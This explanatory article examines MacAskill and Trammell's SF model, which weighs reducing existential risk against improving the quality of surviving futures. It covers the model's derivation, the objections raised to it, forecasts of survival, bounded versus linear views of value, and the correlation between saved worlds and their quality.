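# The SF model: comparing work on humanity's survival with work on the quality of its future

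## What the model says and how it is derived

The SF model is a formula for comparing two ways of improving the long-run future. One is to lower the chance that humanity goes extinct, or meets some equally final disaster, this century. The other is to raise the quality of the future that follows if it does not. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set the formula out in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a technical paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They approximate the expected value of the future as a product:

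EV(future) ≈ S × F

S stands for Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value by 2100. F stands for Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of how good the future could feasibly be. Because the two are multiplied, an extra percentage point of S adds 0.01 × F to their product and an extra point of F adds 0.01 × S, so a point is worth more on whichever factor is lower. MacAskill and Trammell think F is much lower than S, and they conclude that work on F deserves priority comparable to work on survival.

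Forethought published the paper on 3 August 2025 as the last part of a six-part series. The first five essays, two of them co-written by Fin Moorhouse, make the case mostly in prose, and in *Better Futures* MacAskill (2025) refers readers to the supplement for the more careful version. On 20 April 2026 the full text was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. The forum copy of the *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) includes the footnotes, which are the only place where several of the model's assumptions and most of its authors' doubts about it appear.

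### The ideas behind the formula

Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Longtermism, in the sense the derivation requires, is the view that the best actions are those with near-best effects on the far future.

The other two ideas come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Maxipok is his rule of thumb that, when acting for the impartial good, one should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows Maxipok to the letter works on S and ignores F. The model itself only describes this position, though MacAskill has since argued at length that the rule is wrong.

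In the second essay of the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future has value *p* if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. A future is therefore a tenth as good as the best feasible one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people would refuse to trade any future they would be glad to live in for that gamble, which gives some idea of how strong a claim a low F is.

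The definition works only for moral views that can rank every pair of prospects (completeness) and satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory. A view on which some futures are not comparable has no F to estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that completeness is a very substantive assumption.

### From total value to two factors

MacAskill and Trammell begin by defining the value of an outcome as how much better or worse the universe is because of intelligent life that began on Earth. They then cut time at 2100:

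EV = EV(near-term) + EV(future)

Adding the two periods assumes that value is roughly separable over time, so that the centuries before and after the cut can be scored independently and the scores summed. Longtermism then justifies setting aside the first period's term, because it holds that the best action overall must be close to the best for the second period. A reader who rejects longtermism can accept all the algebra that follows and still choose actions by their effect on the first period. MacAskill grants that obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

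Next they fix the scale. The total extinction of Earth-originating life gets value 0 and a best feasible future gets value 1. With the scale in place they divide the future according to whether we survive this century:

EV(future) = P(survival this century) × EV(future given survival) + P(no survival this century) × EV(future given no survival)

"Survival" at this stage means that by 2100 nothing has locked the world into a future of zero value. The second half of the sum is therefore zero by definition.

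What is left still lumps together a civilisation that lasts a billion years and one that makes it to 2100 and collapses in 2300. So they split again, this time by whether civilisation also survives "future centuries", a period on the order of a billion years (they do not ask for survival for ever, which is probably impossible). They drop the branch in which we survive this century and perish later, treating its value as approximately zero. The ground is longtermism again. If almost all expected value lies in the far future, a civilisation that dies early misses almost all of it. That leaves three factors:

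EV(future) ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival in future centuries, given survival this century) × EV(future given survival in both periods)

MacAskill and Trammell reduce the three factors to two by assuming that the middle one, the chance of surviving later centuries, is the same whatever we do now. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number cannot change which option is best, so they divide this factor out. Suppose one programme would raise the product of the other two factors from 0.08 to 0.09 and a rival programme would raise it to 0.10. If the chance of surviving later centuries is one half, the three totals become 0.04, 0.045 and 0.05, and the rival still does twice as much good.

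The outer two factors are S and F. Here F is the expected value of the future given survival this century *and* for a very long time after, a condition that the short definition leaves out.

An action can of course move both factors at once. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give a way to divide up the credit. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b* in which one simply wastes the time or money. Writing P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if we avoid it, they express the gain as

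(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) × K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> × (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The first part is the action's "existential impact", and the second is its "trajectory impact". P and K have the same roles as S and F.

### Why near-zero replaces zero

So far survival has meant avoiding a future of exactly zero value, a definition that MacAskill and Trammell recognize is inadequate. If a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, took control of the world, the future it created would be unlikely to have exactly zero value. Preventing the takeover would therefore count as improving a future in which we survive. Nearly all of longtermists' current work on existential risk would fall under F, and they would learn little from comparing the factors.

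The SF model therefore redefines surviving as the absence of any event that essentially guarantees a *near-zero* future. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how valuable the future will be. Its value is set at 100%, which leaves a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a future worth more than that. A near-zero future is one within 0.1 percentage points of zero on the same scale.

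The change makes the model only slightly less accurate. A failed future may now be worth up to a thousandth of the best feasible one instead of nothing. If S were 80% and F were 10%, ignoring this value would make the total of 0.08 wrong by at most 0.0002. If F were only 1%, the error could reach 2.5% of the total, which is still trivial compared with the uncertainty about F.

The supplement sets the 100% mark using the reader's own probability distribution. In the second essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill instead use a distribution much better informed than ours, because a mark based on a personal one would move whenever the reader learned something. For example, if a reader discovered that far better futures are possible than she had thought, F would fall even though the world's prospects had not changed. The second essay's version seems safer to have in mind.

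MacAskill had already raised the labelling problem in March 2025, when the Effective Altruism Forum was about to debate whether to reduce the risk of extinction or improve the futures in which we survive. He distinguished human extinction, in which the human lineage dies out along with any descendant species or uploaded minds, from total extinction, in which all Earth-originating intelligent life dies out. Human extinction need not mean total extinction, because an AI might kill everyone and run a civilisation of its own, or another species might eventually evolve the intelligence to build one. He warned that if "extinction" meant total extinction, most work on AI safety would count as improving futures where "we" survive, though no one had presented it that way. He suggested asking about four separate aims: getting any future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled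 futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely.

In the August model, he and Trammell keep total extinction as the zero point, but the near-zero band puts the classic takeover scenario back under S. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, which is close to the March scheme, but rejected this. In a footnote to the forum copy, they write that the line between human and non-human control is too blurry, and that the value of an AI-controlled future is not near zero, so the simplification to two factors would fail. They also think some people should work to improve AI-controlled futures.

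The chosen division gives awkward results, as acknowledged in the same footnote. Some AI takeovers and some human coups lower S, while others lower F. An AI civilisation worth 0.05% of the best feasible future would count as an existential catastrophe, but one worth 2% would count as survival with very poor flourishing, even if no humans were left alive. Risks of astronomical suffering, or "s-risks", also fall under F, because a future worth −5%, for example, is well outside the band around zero and so counts as survival.

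If aliens would have made good use of the resources that a worthless AI seizes, the AI's takeover does great harm. Its value is then far below zero, so under the literal definition it too counts as survival. MacAskill and Trammell say they do not want to win the argument by reclassifying takeover prevention as work on F, so for this comparison they move the zero point to a takeover by a non-sentient AI that spreads and has a valueless goal.

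They call the near-zero standard a natural way to make precise what people already mean by existential catastrophe, but this is doubtful. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and agrees that extinction alone is too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent totalitarian regime or a nuclear war from which advanced civilisation never recovers. But the broader definitions she considers are based on losing a *large fraction* of the future's value, or of its expected value. An event that cuts the expected value of the future from 30% to 3% destroys nine-tenths of it, which is surely a large fraction, yet on the SF model it is only a fall in F, not an existential catastrophe. The same would be true of many stable dictatorships. The stricter the test for catastrophe, the more of the possible loss counts as a fall in F, so some of the apparent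 case for a new field of work is a case for work on problems that existential-risk researchers already worry about.

The cut-off also errs in the opposite direction, because a future that counts as near-zero can still be a good one. Moorhouse (2026), in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, warns of a "missing mood" in measuring everything against the best feasible future, since a world far better than ours, with real joy and freedom, might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. On moral views that give great weight to scale, a happy civilisation that stays on Earth permanently could have less than a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. Any event that guaranteed such a future would then count as an existential catastrophe, though few people use the term that way.

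### The objection from lasting safety

A commenter on MacAskill's launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), challenged the step that divides out survival in later centuries. The commenter argued that longtermists should aim for "existential security", a lasting reduction of risk to very low levels, rather than survival through one century, because a civilisation that reaches 2100 with the dangers still in place is on course to die later. By that harder standard, humanity may be far from the ceiling on survival, which would weaken the argument that F has more room to rise.

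The philosopher David Thorstad had put numbers on the worry two years earlier, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He points out that existential risk recurs. If the risk is *r* in every century, the chance of lasting N centuries is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be as low as about one in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. At a constant 20%, humanity can expect about four more centuries after this one.

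MacAskill made three points in reply to the commenter. The first is that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of raising S and the value of raising F by the same factor. This is correct because, if L is the chance of surviving later centuries, the total is S × L × F. A point of S is then worth 0.01 × L × F and a point of F is worth 0.01 × S × L, so L cancels when the two are compared.

This settles the narrow question of which factor matters more, but not every step of the derivation holds if risk stays constant. At a constant risk of 20% per century, L over a billion years is practically zero. Nearly all of the expected value after 2100 would then come from civilisations that survive this century and die out within the next few, which is the branch that MacAskill and Trammell dropped as negligible. One could still write the total as S times the value of a short future, but there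 would be much less reason to care so much more about the time after 2100 than the time before it.

The model therefore relies on another of MacAskill's claims, that if we survive the next century, the future is, in expectation, very long. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries. In his view, wealth and technology would protect against natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation against engineered diseases, and settlements in space against any local collapse. Aligned AI would hold off misaligned AI and enforce treaties indefinitely. If such a state is more likely than not, L is fairly large and the dropped branch is small. Thorstad calls the view that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a low level the Time of Perils Hypothesis. The SF model only needs a decent chance that something like this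 hypothesis is true.

The model assumes that we cannot affect L. MacAskill and Trammell say in the footnotes that this is not strictly true. They expect that dropping the assumption would help their case, because the actions that would lower long-run risk, such as making human decision-making wiser and more reflective, look more like work on F than work on S.

Another commenter was unconvinced and offered space settlement as a counterexample. If each of *n* settlements has an independent chance *p* of dying out in a given period, the chance that all of them do is *p*<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks very quickly as *n* grows. Even in a rough model where the settlements' risks are partly linked and each has a 0.2% chance of dying out per year, five of them would have about a 91% chance of lasting 100,000 years. Spreading out does not in itself make life in the settlements better. It is fairly clearly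 work on L, so a formula without L cannot account for it.

### The assumption that the future is good

MacAskill and Trammell also assume, in a single sentence, that F is currently positive, which makes a higher S better than a lower one. If F were negative, the product would fall as S rose, and preventing extinction would make things worse in expectation.

A commenter on the launch post considered that possibility realistic and described two ways it could happen. First, most wild animals may have bad lives, they far outnumber people, and we have no good idea how to help them. Second, future societies may create enormous numbers of digital minds, perhaps to use them, without understanding consciousness well enough to know whether they suffer. The commenter concluded that promoting flourishing is the more robust of the two aims.

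The commenter is right in terms of the formula. Raising F by one point adds 0.01 × S, and S is never negative because it is a probability. Raising F therefore helps even if the future is bad on balance, while raising S helps only if the future is good. So the case for survival work depends on the assumption that F is positive, and dropping that assumption would not weaken the case for raising F.

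MacAskill agreed with the core of the objection, which he said was part of what had drawn him to the subject, but he rejected the part about wild animals. The sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects digital beings in our solar system alone to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. The commenter answered that some catastrophes might kill all the humans and leave the animals, though this bears more on what extinction would be like than on F. MacAskill also said that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be far from robust, which the formula does not show. Another participant had given the example of legal rights for digital beings, which might protect them from abuse but might also make humans a powerless minority almost at once. Raising F is always good, but it is much harder to know that one has raised F than that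 one has prevented an extinction.

The series itself contains little about futures worse than extinction. In April 2026 a reader asked why it took a net-positive future for granted, given how different from us our descendants may be. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill do not think negative futures should be ignored or are very unlikely in absolute terms, but left them out to make a more focused argument about improving good futures. In a footnote to the opening essay, MacAskill writes that he suspects work on the upside is generally the higher priority, "although I'm far from certain". Allowing for moral uncertainty, he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times the weight of comparable goods, but he expects people to create bads less often than they pass up chances to create goods, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

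## How much value is at stake in each factor

Effective altruists often compare problems by scale (the value at stake), neglectedness (how few resources a problem receives) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would produce). The SF model applies most directly to scale. Forethought gives an example in which S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one percentage point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008, which is eight times as much.

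MacAskill and Trammell prefer a proportional measure, taken from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, that compares the good done by removing the same fraction of each problem. The risk of catastrophe in the example is 20%, so removing 1% of it raises S by 0.2 points and the total by 0.0002. F is 90 points below its ceiling, so removing 1% of the shortfall raises F by 0.9 points and the total by 0.0072, which is 36 times as much.

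Solving each problem completely gives the same ratio. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill calculates that eliminating all risk to survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while raising F to its maximum would add 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain, because 0.8 × 0.125 equals 1 × 0.1.

The general ratios, with the gain from F on top, are:

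- for one percentage point of each factor, S / F
- for an equal fraction of each shortfall, S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S))

As long as F is positive, both exceed 1 exactly when S is greater than F. This is obvious for the first ratio. The second exceeds 1 when S − SF is greater than F − SF, and the SF terms cancel. The second ratio is also the odds of S divided by the odds of F (4 to 1 against 1 to 9 in the example), which is why it grows so fast as S nears 100% and F nears zero. MacAskill and Trammell give three cases:

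| S | F | Gain from removing 1% of the risk to survival | Gain from removing 1% of the shortfall in F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

The last row corrects an error in Forethought's figures. Forethought gives gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801, which come from removing all of each problem instead of 1% of it, but the ratio is correct either way. By the percentage-point measure, the three cases give ratios of 1.3, 19 and 99.

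MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of this range and, given their uncertainty, put the scale of the shortfall in F at about 100 times that of the risk to survival. MacAskill adds in a footnote that a reader's expected ratio may be larger than her median ratio if she takes the extreme cases seriously. That is true, but a reader who maximises expected value should compare the expected gains rather than rely on the expected ratio. Suppose each row of the table has a one-in-three chance of being correct. The average of the ratios is about 3,400, but the average gain from completely solving each problem is 0.736 for F and 0.059 for S, a ratio of about 12. Nearly all the expected value of survival work comes from the first row, where the risk is high and the future is worth saving. A moderate chance that F is high therefore brings the ratio of expected gains well below 100.

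### Estimates of survival

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill supports a high S with three forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of extinction at about 4%, and a 2022 survey of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 16% covers every kind of existential catastrophe. The series also cites a survey of AI researchers. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to how the question was framed.

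More recent estimates vary much more. In March 2025, Tremlett hosted a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. Moorhouse put the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life this century at much less than 1%, partly because he counted surviving AIs as intelligent life. MacAskill gave 1 to 5% for reaching a point of no return, after which no technological species would ever evolve again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI development, thought that without one a misaligned superintelligence was about 90% likely to wipe out the biosphere. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) similarly argued that humanity's complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not.

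Experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Civilisation could recover from many such events, so this is weak evidence about S.

It is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters' and subject specialists' 2022 predictions with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100. A professional forecaster commenting on MacAskill's launch post also warned that most professional forecasters have little faith in superforecasters' long-range predictions.

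Another commenter, who works on AI alignment, argued that a risk below 10% isn't credible if you look at the problem in detail, and that people grow more pessimistic the longer they study it. Others answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. MacAskill concedes in the post that his argument fails for readers who think an AI catastrophe is very likely.

Flourishing loses its advantage in scale only if catastrophe is likely enough to make S no higher than F. With F at 10%, someone who gives catastrophe even odds still gets a ratio of 9 by the proportional measure, but at Colbourn's 90% the advantage disappears. Someone less pessimistic about survival can also reject the advantage if she is more optimistic about the survivors. If she thinks a civilisation able to control superintelligence would achieve half of what is possible, F is 50%. With S at 30%, the ratio is then 0.43,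 so survival has more than twice the scale.

### Why the future might fall far short

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill once put F below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10%, and settled on 5 to 10% after more analysis. With S at 80%, the ratio is 76 if F is 5% and 36 if F is 10%.

The case for a low F begins with the claim that few likely futures come close to the best. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which value is linear in resources, so that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. We could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, if the other galaxies were not put to very good use.

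The value of a future depends on how it uses matter and energy as well as on its size. Some use must produce the most value per unit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the distribution is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than almost all the others. Wealth and scientific citations follow this pattern. They also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what minds very unlike ours might experience, though the argument requires only that a few uses be much better than the rest.

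They offer a toy model of how one flaw can ruin an otherwise good future. In it, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03. A future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64, so F would be roughly 5% when measured against that future. With three factors, it would be about 14%. The model shows how F could be low, but we can't use it to work out F because nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent.

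Even a small target is easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers want to build them. The next question is whether future people will aim at what is best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most will. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to converge. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

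Trade between people with different values is more promising. Those who want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But two groups with different linear views would compete for the same galaxies and usually have much less to gain from a deal. One group could also extort concessions from another by threatening to create something the other abhors, such as mistreated animals. On views that give bads much more weight than goods, even a small share of resources used to carry out such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

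These arguments make a low F plausible, but MacAskill's 5 to 10% is a judgement, not the result of a calculation.

### If value has a ceiling

MacAskill himself finds it hard to accept the linear view. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, he described a common-sense utopia: a very large population of very happy people, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, with no war and a restored natural world. This civilisation never leaves the solar system, and it ends with the sun in about five billion years. We could eventually reach roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so a linear view could give the common-sense utopia less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all possible value. On that view, it would be better to accept almost certain extinction for a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of an ideal society around every star. MacAskill called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.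 He was also troubled by a much less extreme gamble, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the size.

F could be high if value has an upper bound and common-sense utopia is more than halfway to it, which is a natural view to take. If the average surviving future were worth 80% and S were also 80%, the two problems would have equal scale.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a technical reason to accept a bound, which is that the axioms of expected utility theory require one when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. He also pointed out that the bound could be so high that nearly all of the possible value would still be out of reach. MacAskill agreed that this was possible, but thought that people accept a bound because of common-sense intuitions, which imply a low one.

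Moorhouse and MacAskill reply in Forethought's second essay that most bounded views make a near-best future hard to reach. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, our contribution is a tiny part of the total. A small stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so the view is linear in practice.

If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view's implications depend heavily on how it combines goods with bads. Suppose it scores them separately and symmetrically. One solar system of good lives takes us more than halfway to the upper bound, so one solar system of bad lives takes us more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> solar systems would then lose more than half of its possible value if the lives in just one of them were bad. A view that subtracts bads from goods before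 applying the bound avoids this, but it has another strange result. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by goods elsewhere, adding one happy solar system would turn a future with a total value of zero into a near-best one.

This is a serious problem for bounded views, but it does not show that F is low. Perhaps only a few theories allow an easy utopia, but a reader can still give them a lot of weight, because she might be more confident that common-sense utopia is excellent than she is in any principle for adding up goods and bads.

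In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Giving the three views equal weight makes it worth about 0.53. If F were also 0.53 and S were 80%, the ratio would be about 3.5 instead of 36.

They reject this way of averaging because it assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Learning that the universe was a billion times larger than we thought would then cut the linear view's influence a billionfold, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more influence over choices between futures better than extinction. They call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no strong conclusions from them.

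### Whether the two estimates fit together

On a linear view, the common-sense utopia and even the ideal Milky Way fall inside the near-zero band, so locking in either this century would count as a failure to survive. But Metaculus and the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction, not of permanently losing other galaxies. Someone who uses their forecasts for S and a linear view for F is counting the same futures as survival in one estimate and as nearly worthless in the other.

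Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction or a valueless AI takeover this century, and a 40% chance of locking in a pleasant future worth almost nothing on the linear scale. In the remaining 40% of cases, the future is worth 20% on average. If everything but extinction and takeover counts as survival, we get the familiar figures of S = 80% and F = 10%. The model's definition doesn't count the nearly worthless futures as survival, so S is 40% and F is 20%. Both pairs multiply to 0.08, but the percentage-point ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the proportional ratio falls from 36 to 2.7.

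The right size for the correction depends on the chance of such a lock-in before 2100. A future still counts as survival if its bad outcome was not yet guaranteed by then. In the March debate, MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. Lock-in would not always lead to a future with near-zero value. Some forecasts of human extinction also introduce an error in the other direction, because they include takeovers by AIs that go on to create something of value, which the model counts as survival.

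A bounded view mostly avoids the mismatch because pleasant futures are no longer worth close to zero, but it also makes a low F harder to defend. For S to be very high and F very low, most futures must either be worth more than 0.1% of the best future but still far less than it, or remain undecided in 2100.

The correction weakens the claim that F has a much larger scale than S. Preventing a bad but pleasant lock-in may be just as important whichever factor it falls under.

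### If others would take our place

MacAskill and Trammell argue that some work on survival is worth less than it seems because other intelligent life might replace us. If humans died out but other species survived, they think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, given the hundreds of millions of years it would have to do so. A pandemic that killed only humans would then leave a good chance of "survival" in the model's sense. If that chance were 60%, reducing the risk of such a pandemic by one percentage point would raise S by only 0.4 percentage points.

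Mogensen was more doubtful. He found it reasonably plausible that evolution does not tend to repeatedly produce technology that, like ours, is passed down and improved over generations. If so, an engineered pandemic might be the most important way for intelligent life from Earth to end.

MacAskill and Trammell also put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe, if no intelligent life from Earth did so, at about even. They argue that this lowers F. Let f be the expected value of our future without aliens, f\* the value of the best feasible future, and A the fraction of our resources that aliens would use if we were absent. They assume that we and the aliens would split these contested resources evenly, that both would use them equally well on average, and that value is linear in resources. Their formula is

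F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

The subtracted term is the value that aliens would have created with the resources they lose to us. If f is 0.1, f\* is 1 and A is 0.5, F falls from 10% to 7.7%.

The formula seems to leave something out. If the contested resources are split evenly, we also lose half of them to the aliens, but f and f\* still give us the value of all of them. Our expected future should be worth f(1 − A/2), and subtracting the aliens' loss leaves f(1 − A). Treating the best feasible future in the same way gives

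F = f(1 − A) / (f\*(1 − A/2) − fA/2)

With the same numbers, F is 6.9%. The correction strengthens the paper's point because, with S at 80%, the proportional ratio rises from 36 to 54, rather than to 48 as under the published formula. The correction also gives the right answer when aliens would use all the same resources just as well as we would (A = 1). Our presence then adds nothing on average, so F should be zero, but the published formula gives 5.3%.

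The difference grows with A. In an argument about decision theory, a commenter on the launch post thought that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources we left behind. At 84%, F would be about 3.0% by the corrected formula and 6.1% by the published one.

All of this applies to catastrophes that leave the resources free for aliens. A valueless AI that spread through space would take them from the aliens just as we would. When MacAskill and Trammell compare our future with such a takeover, they treat the takeover as the zero point and say that aliens still lower F. Their assumptions do not seem to support this. If the AI would take the same share of the contested resources as we would, the aliens lose equally in both cases and their loss cancels out. Our expected future is then worth f(1 − A/2) and the best feasible one f\*(1 − A/2), so F is f/f\*, still 10%. The possibility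 of aliens therefore doesn't change the comparison for anyone who thinks such a takeover is the main threat to survival.

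## How survival and flourishing depend on each other

All the ratios so far assume that someone can raise S without changing F. That may be impossible even for an action that doesn't change the quality of any particular future, because the worlds that need saving may be worse than average, in which case saving them lowers F.

Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, raised this problem seven years before the SF model. An attempt to prevent a catastrophe makes a difference only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Its value therefore depends on how good the future is in those worlds, not on how good it is on average.

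His example concerned human nature. Perhaps violence will keep declining until people live in permanent peace, or perhaps people will always have some rage that occasionally leads to torture and world war. An asteroid is equally likely to hit in either case, so deflecting it saves an average world. A nuclear war is more likely if people are incurably violent, so preventing one mostly saves violent worlds. If the future of those worlds would be bad enough, the risk of nuclear war is a safeguard, because a war could end them before something worse happens.

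Commenters found two weaknesses in the example. First, much of the risk of nuclear war comes from accidents, which are poor evidence of a violent future. Trammell agreed that there might be little difference, in that case, between preventing a nuclear war and deflecting an asteroid. Second, human behaviour can change, and over centuries culture or even changes to our biology could weaken the impulses that nearly caused a war this century. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against his example but not against the general point, since beliefs about technology, or many other things, could also link the level of risk to the value of the future.

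### The two-state example

MacAskill and Trammell later gave a numerical example of the idea for Forethought. In it, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. These average to the familiar 10% for F and 20% for the risk.

Now suppose we learn that an intervention has averted a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Bayes' rule gives the probability that we live in the badly run world:

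P(badly run | catastrophe averted) = (0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%

The expected F of the world we have saved is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that raising S by one point is worth about a fifth as much as it seemed to be when F was 10%.

The model defines F as the expected value of the future *given survival*, so the 10% isn't quite F. Well-run worlds survive more often (98% of the time, against 62%), so about 61% of surviving worlds are well run. This makes F 12.0% and the total value 0.0962 instead of 0.08. With the corrected F, a saved world is worth about a sixth as much as the average surviving one.

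Eliminating all risk in both worlds would raise the total from 0.0962 to 0.1, a gain of 0.0038, compared with 0.02 when S and F were independent. Raising F to 100% in both worlds would add about 0.704, so the ratio between the two gains is 185 instead of 36.

### What the discount depends on

The calculation assumes that the intervention is equally likely to avert a catastrophe in either world, so that it removes the same fraction of the risk in each. The badly run world has 19 times as much risk, so it gets a cut 19 times as large. Other interventions could divide their effect differently. Each row below lowers the average risk by one percentage point:

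| Where the risk falls | Cut in well-run world (points) | Cut in badly run world (points) | Gain in total value | Average F of worlds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction in both | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.00019 | 1.9% |
| Same number of points in both | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 10% |
| Badly run world only | 0 | 2 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Well-run world only | 2 | 0 | 0.0019 | 19% |

Cutting risk by the same number of percentage points in both worlds removes most of the discount, and cutting it only in the well-run world turns the discount into a bonus. But the well-run world has only two percentage points of risk to remove, so any large reduction in the average risk has to come mostly from the badly run world.

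How an intervention works therefore matters. A safety technique that AI developers must choose to adopt might do the most good where developers are careful, while a shelter or an emergency vaccine might matter most where governments have been reckless. Trammell liked a commenter's suggestion of widening people's moral concern to include more beings. This would lower the risk of war only by making people more compassionate, so the worlds it saved would be disproportionately good ones.

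A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that achieving existential security, the lasting reduction of risk to very low levels, probably takes a great deal of coordination, so a world that has achieved it may well be better than average. The commenter admitted that permanent mass surveillance might achieve it too.

The discount could also exceed 100%. In a footnote for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell say that worlds with a high risk of catastrophe plausibly also have a higher risk of threats and astronomical suffering. If F in the example were 22% in the well-run world and −2% in the badly run one, the average would still be 10%, but the expected F of a saved world would be −0.8%. Preventing catastrophes would then do harm on average, even though the future as a whole would be worth having.

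Another footnote extends the argument to later centuries. A world that has just needed saving is probably prone to catastrophe, so it is less likely to last. The chance of surviving later centuries then no longer cancels when we compare S with F. If saved worlds were half as likely to last as other survivors, the value of work on S would halve again.

A similar discount would apply to F if S were lower than average in the worlds where someone succeeds in raising F. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to expect this, but their own reasoning seems to provide one. In a well-run world, other people would probably do the work on flourishing anyway, so one person's contribution is more likely to matter in a badly run world. The effect is small, because even if the work succeeded only in the badly run world, where S is 62% instead of 80%, a point of F would lose less than a quarter of its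 value.

### Whether endangered worlds are worse

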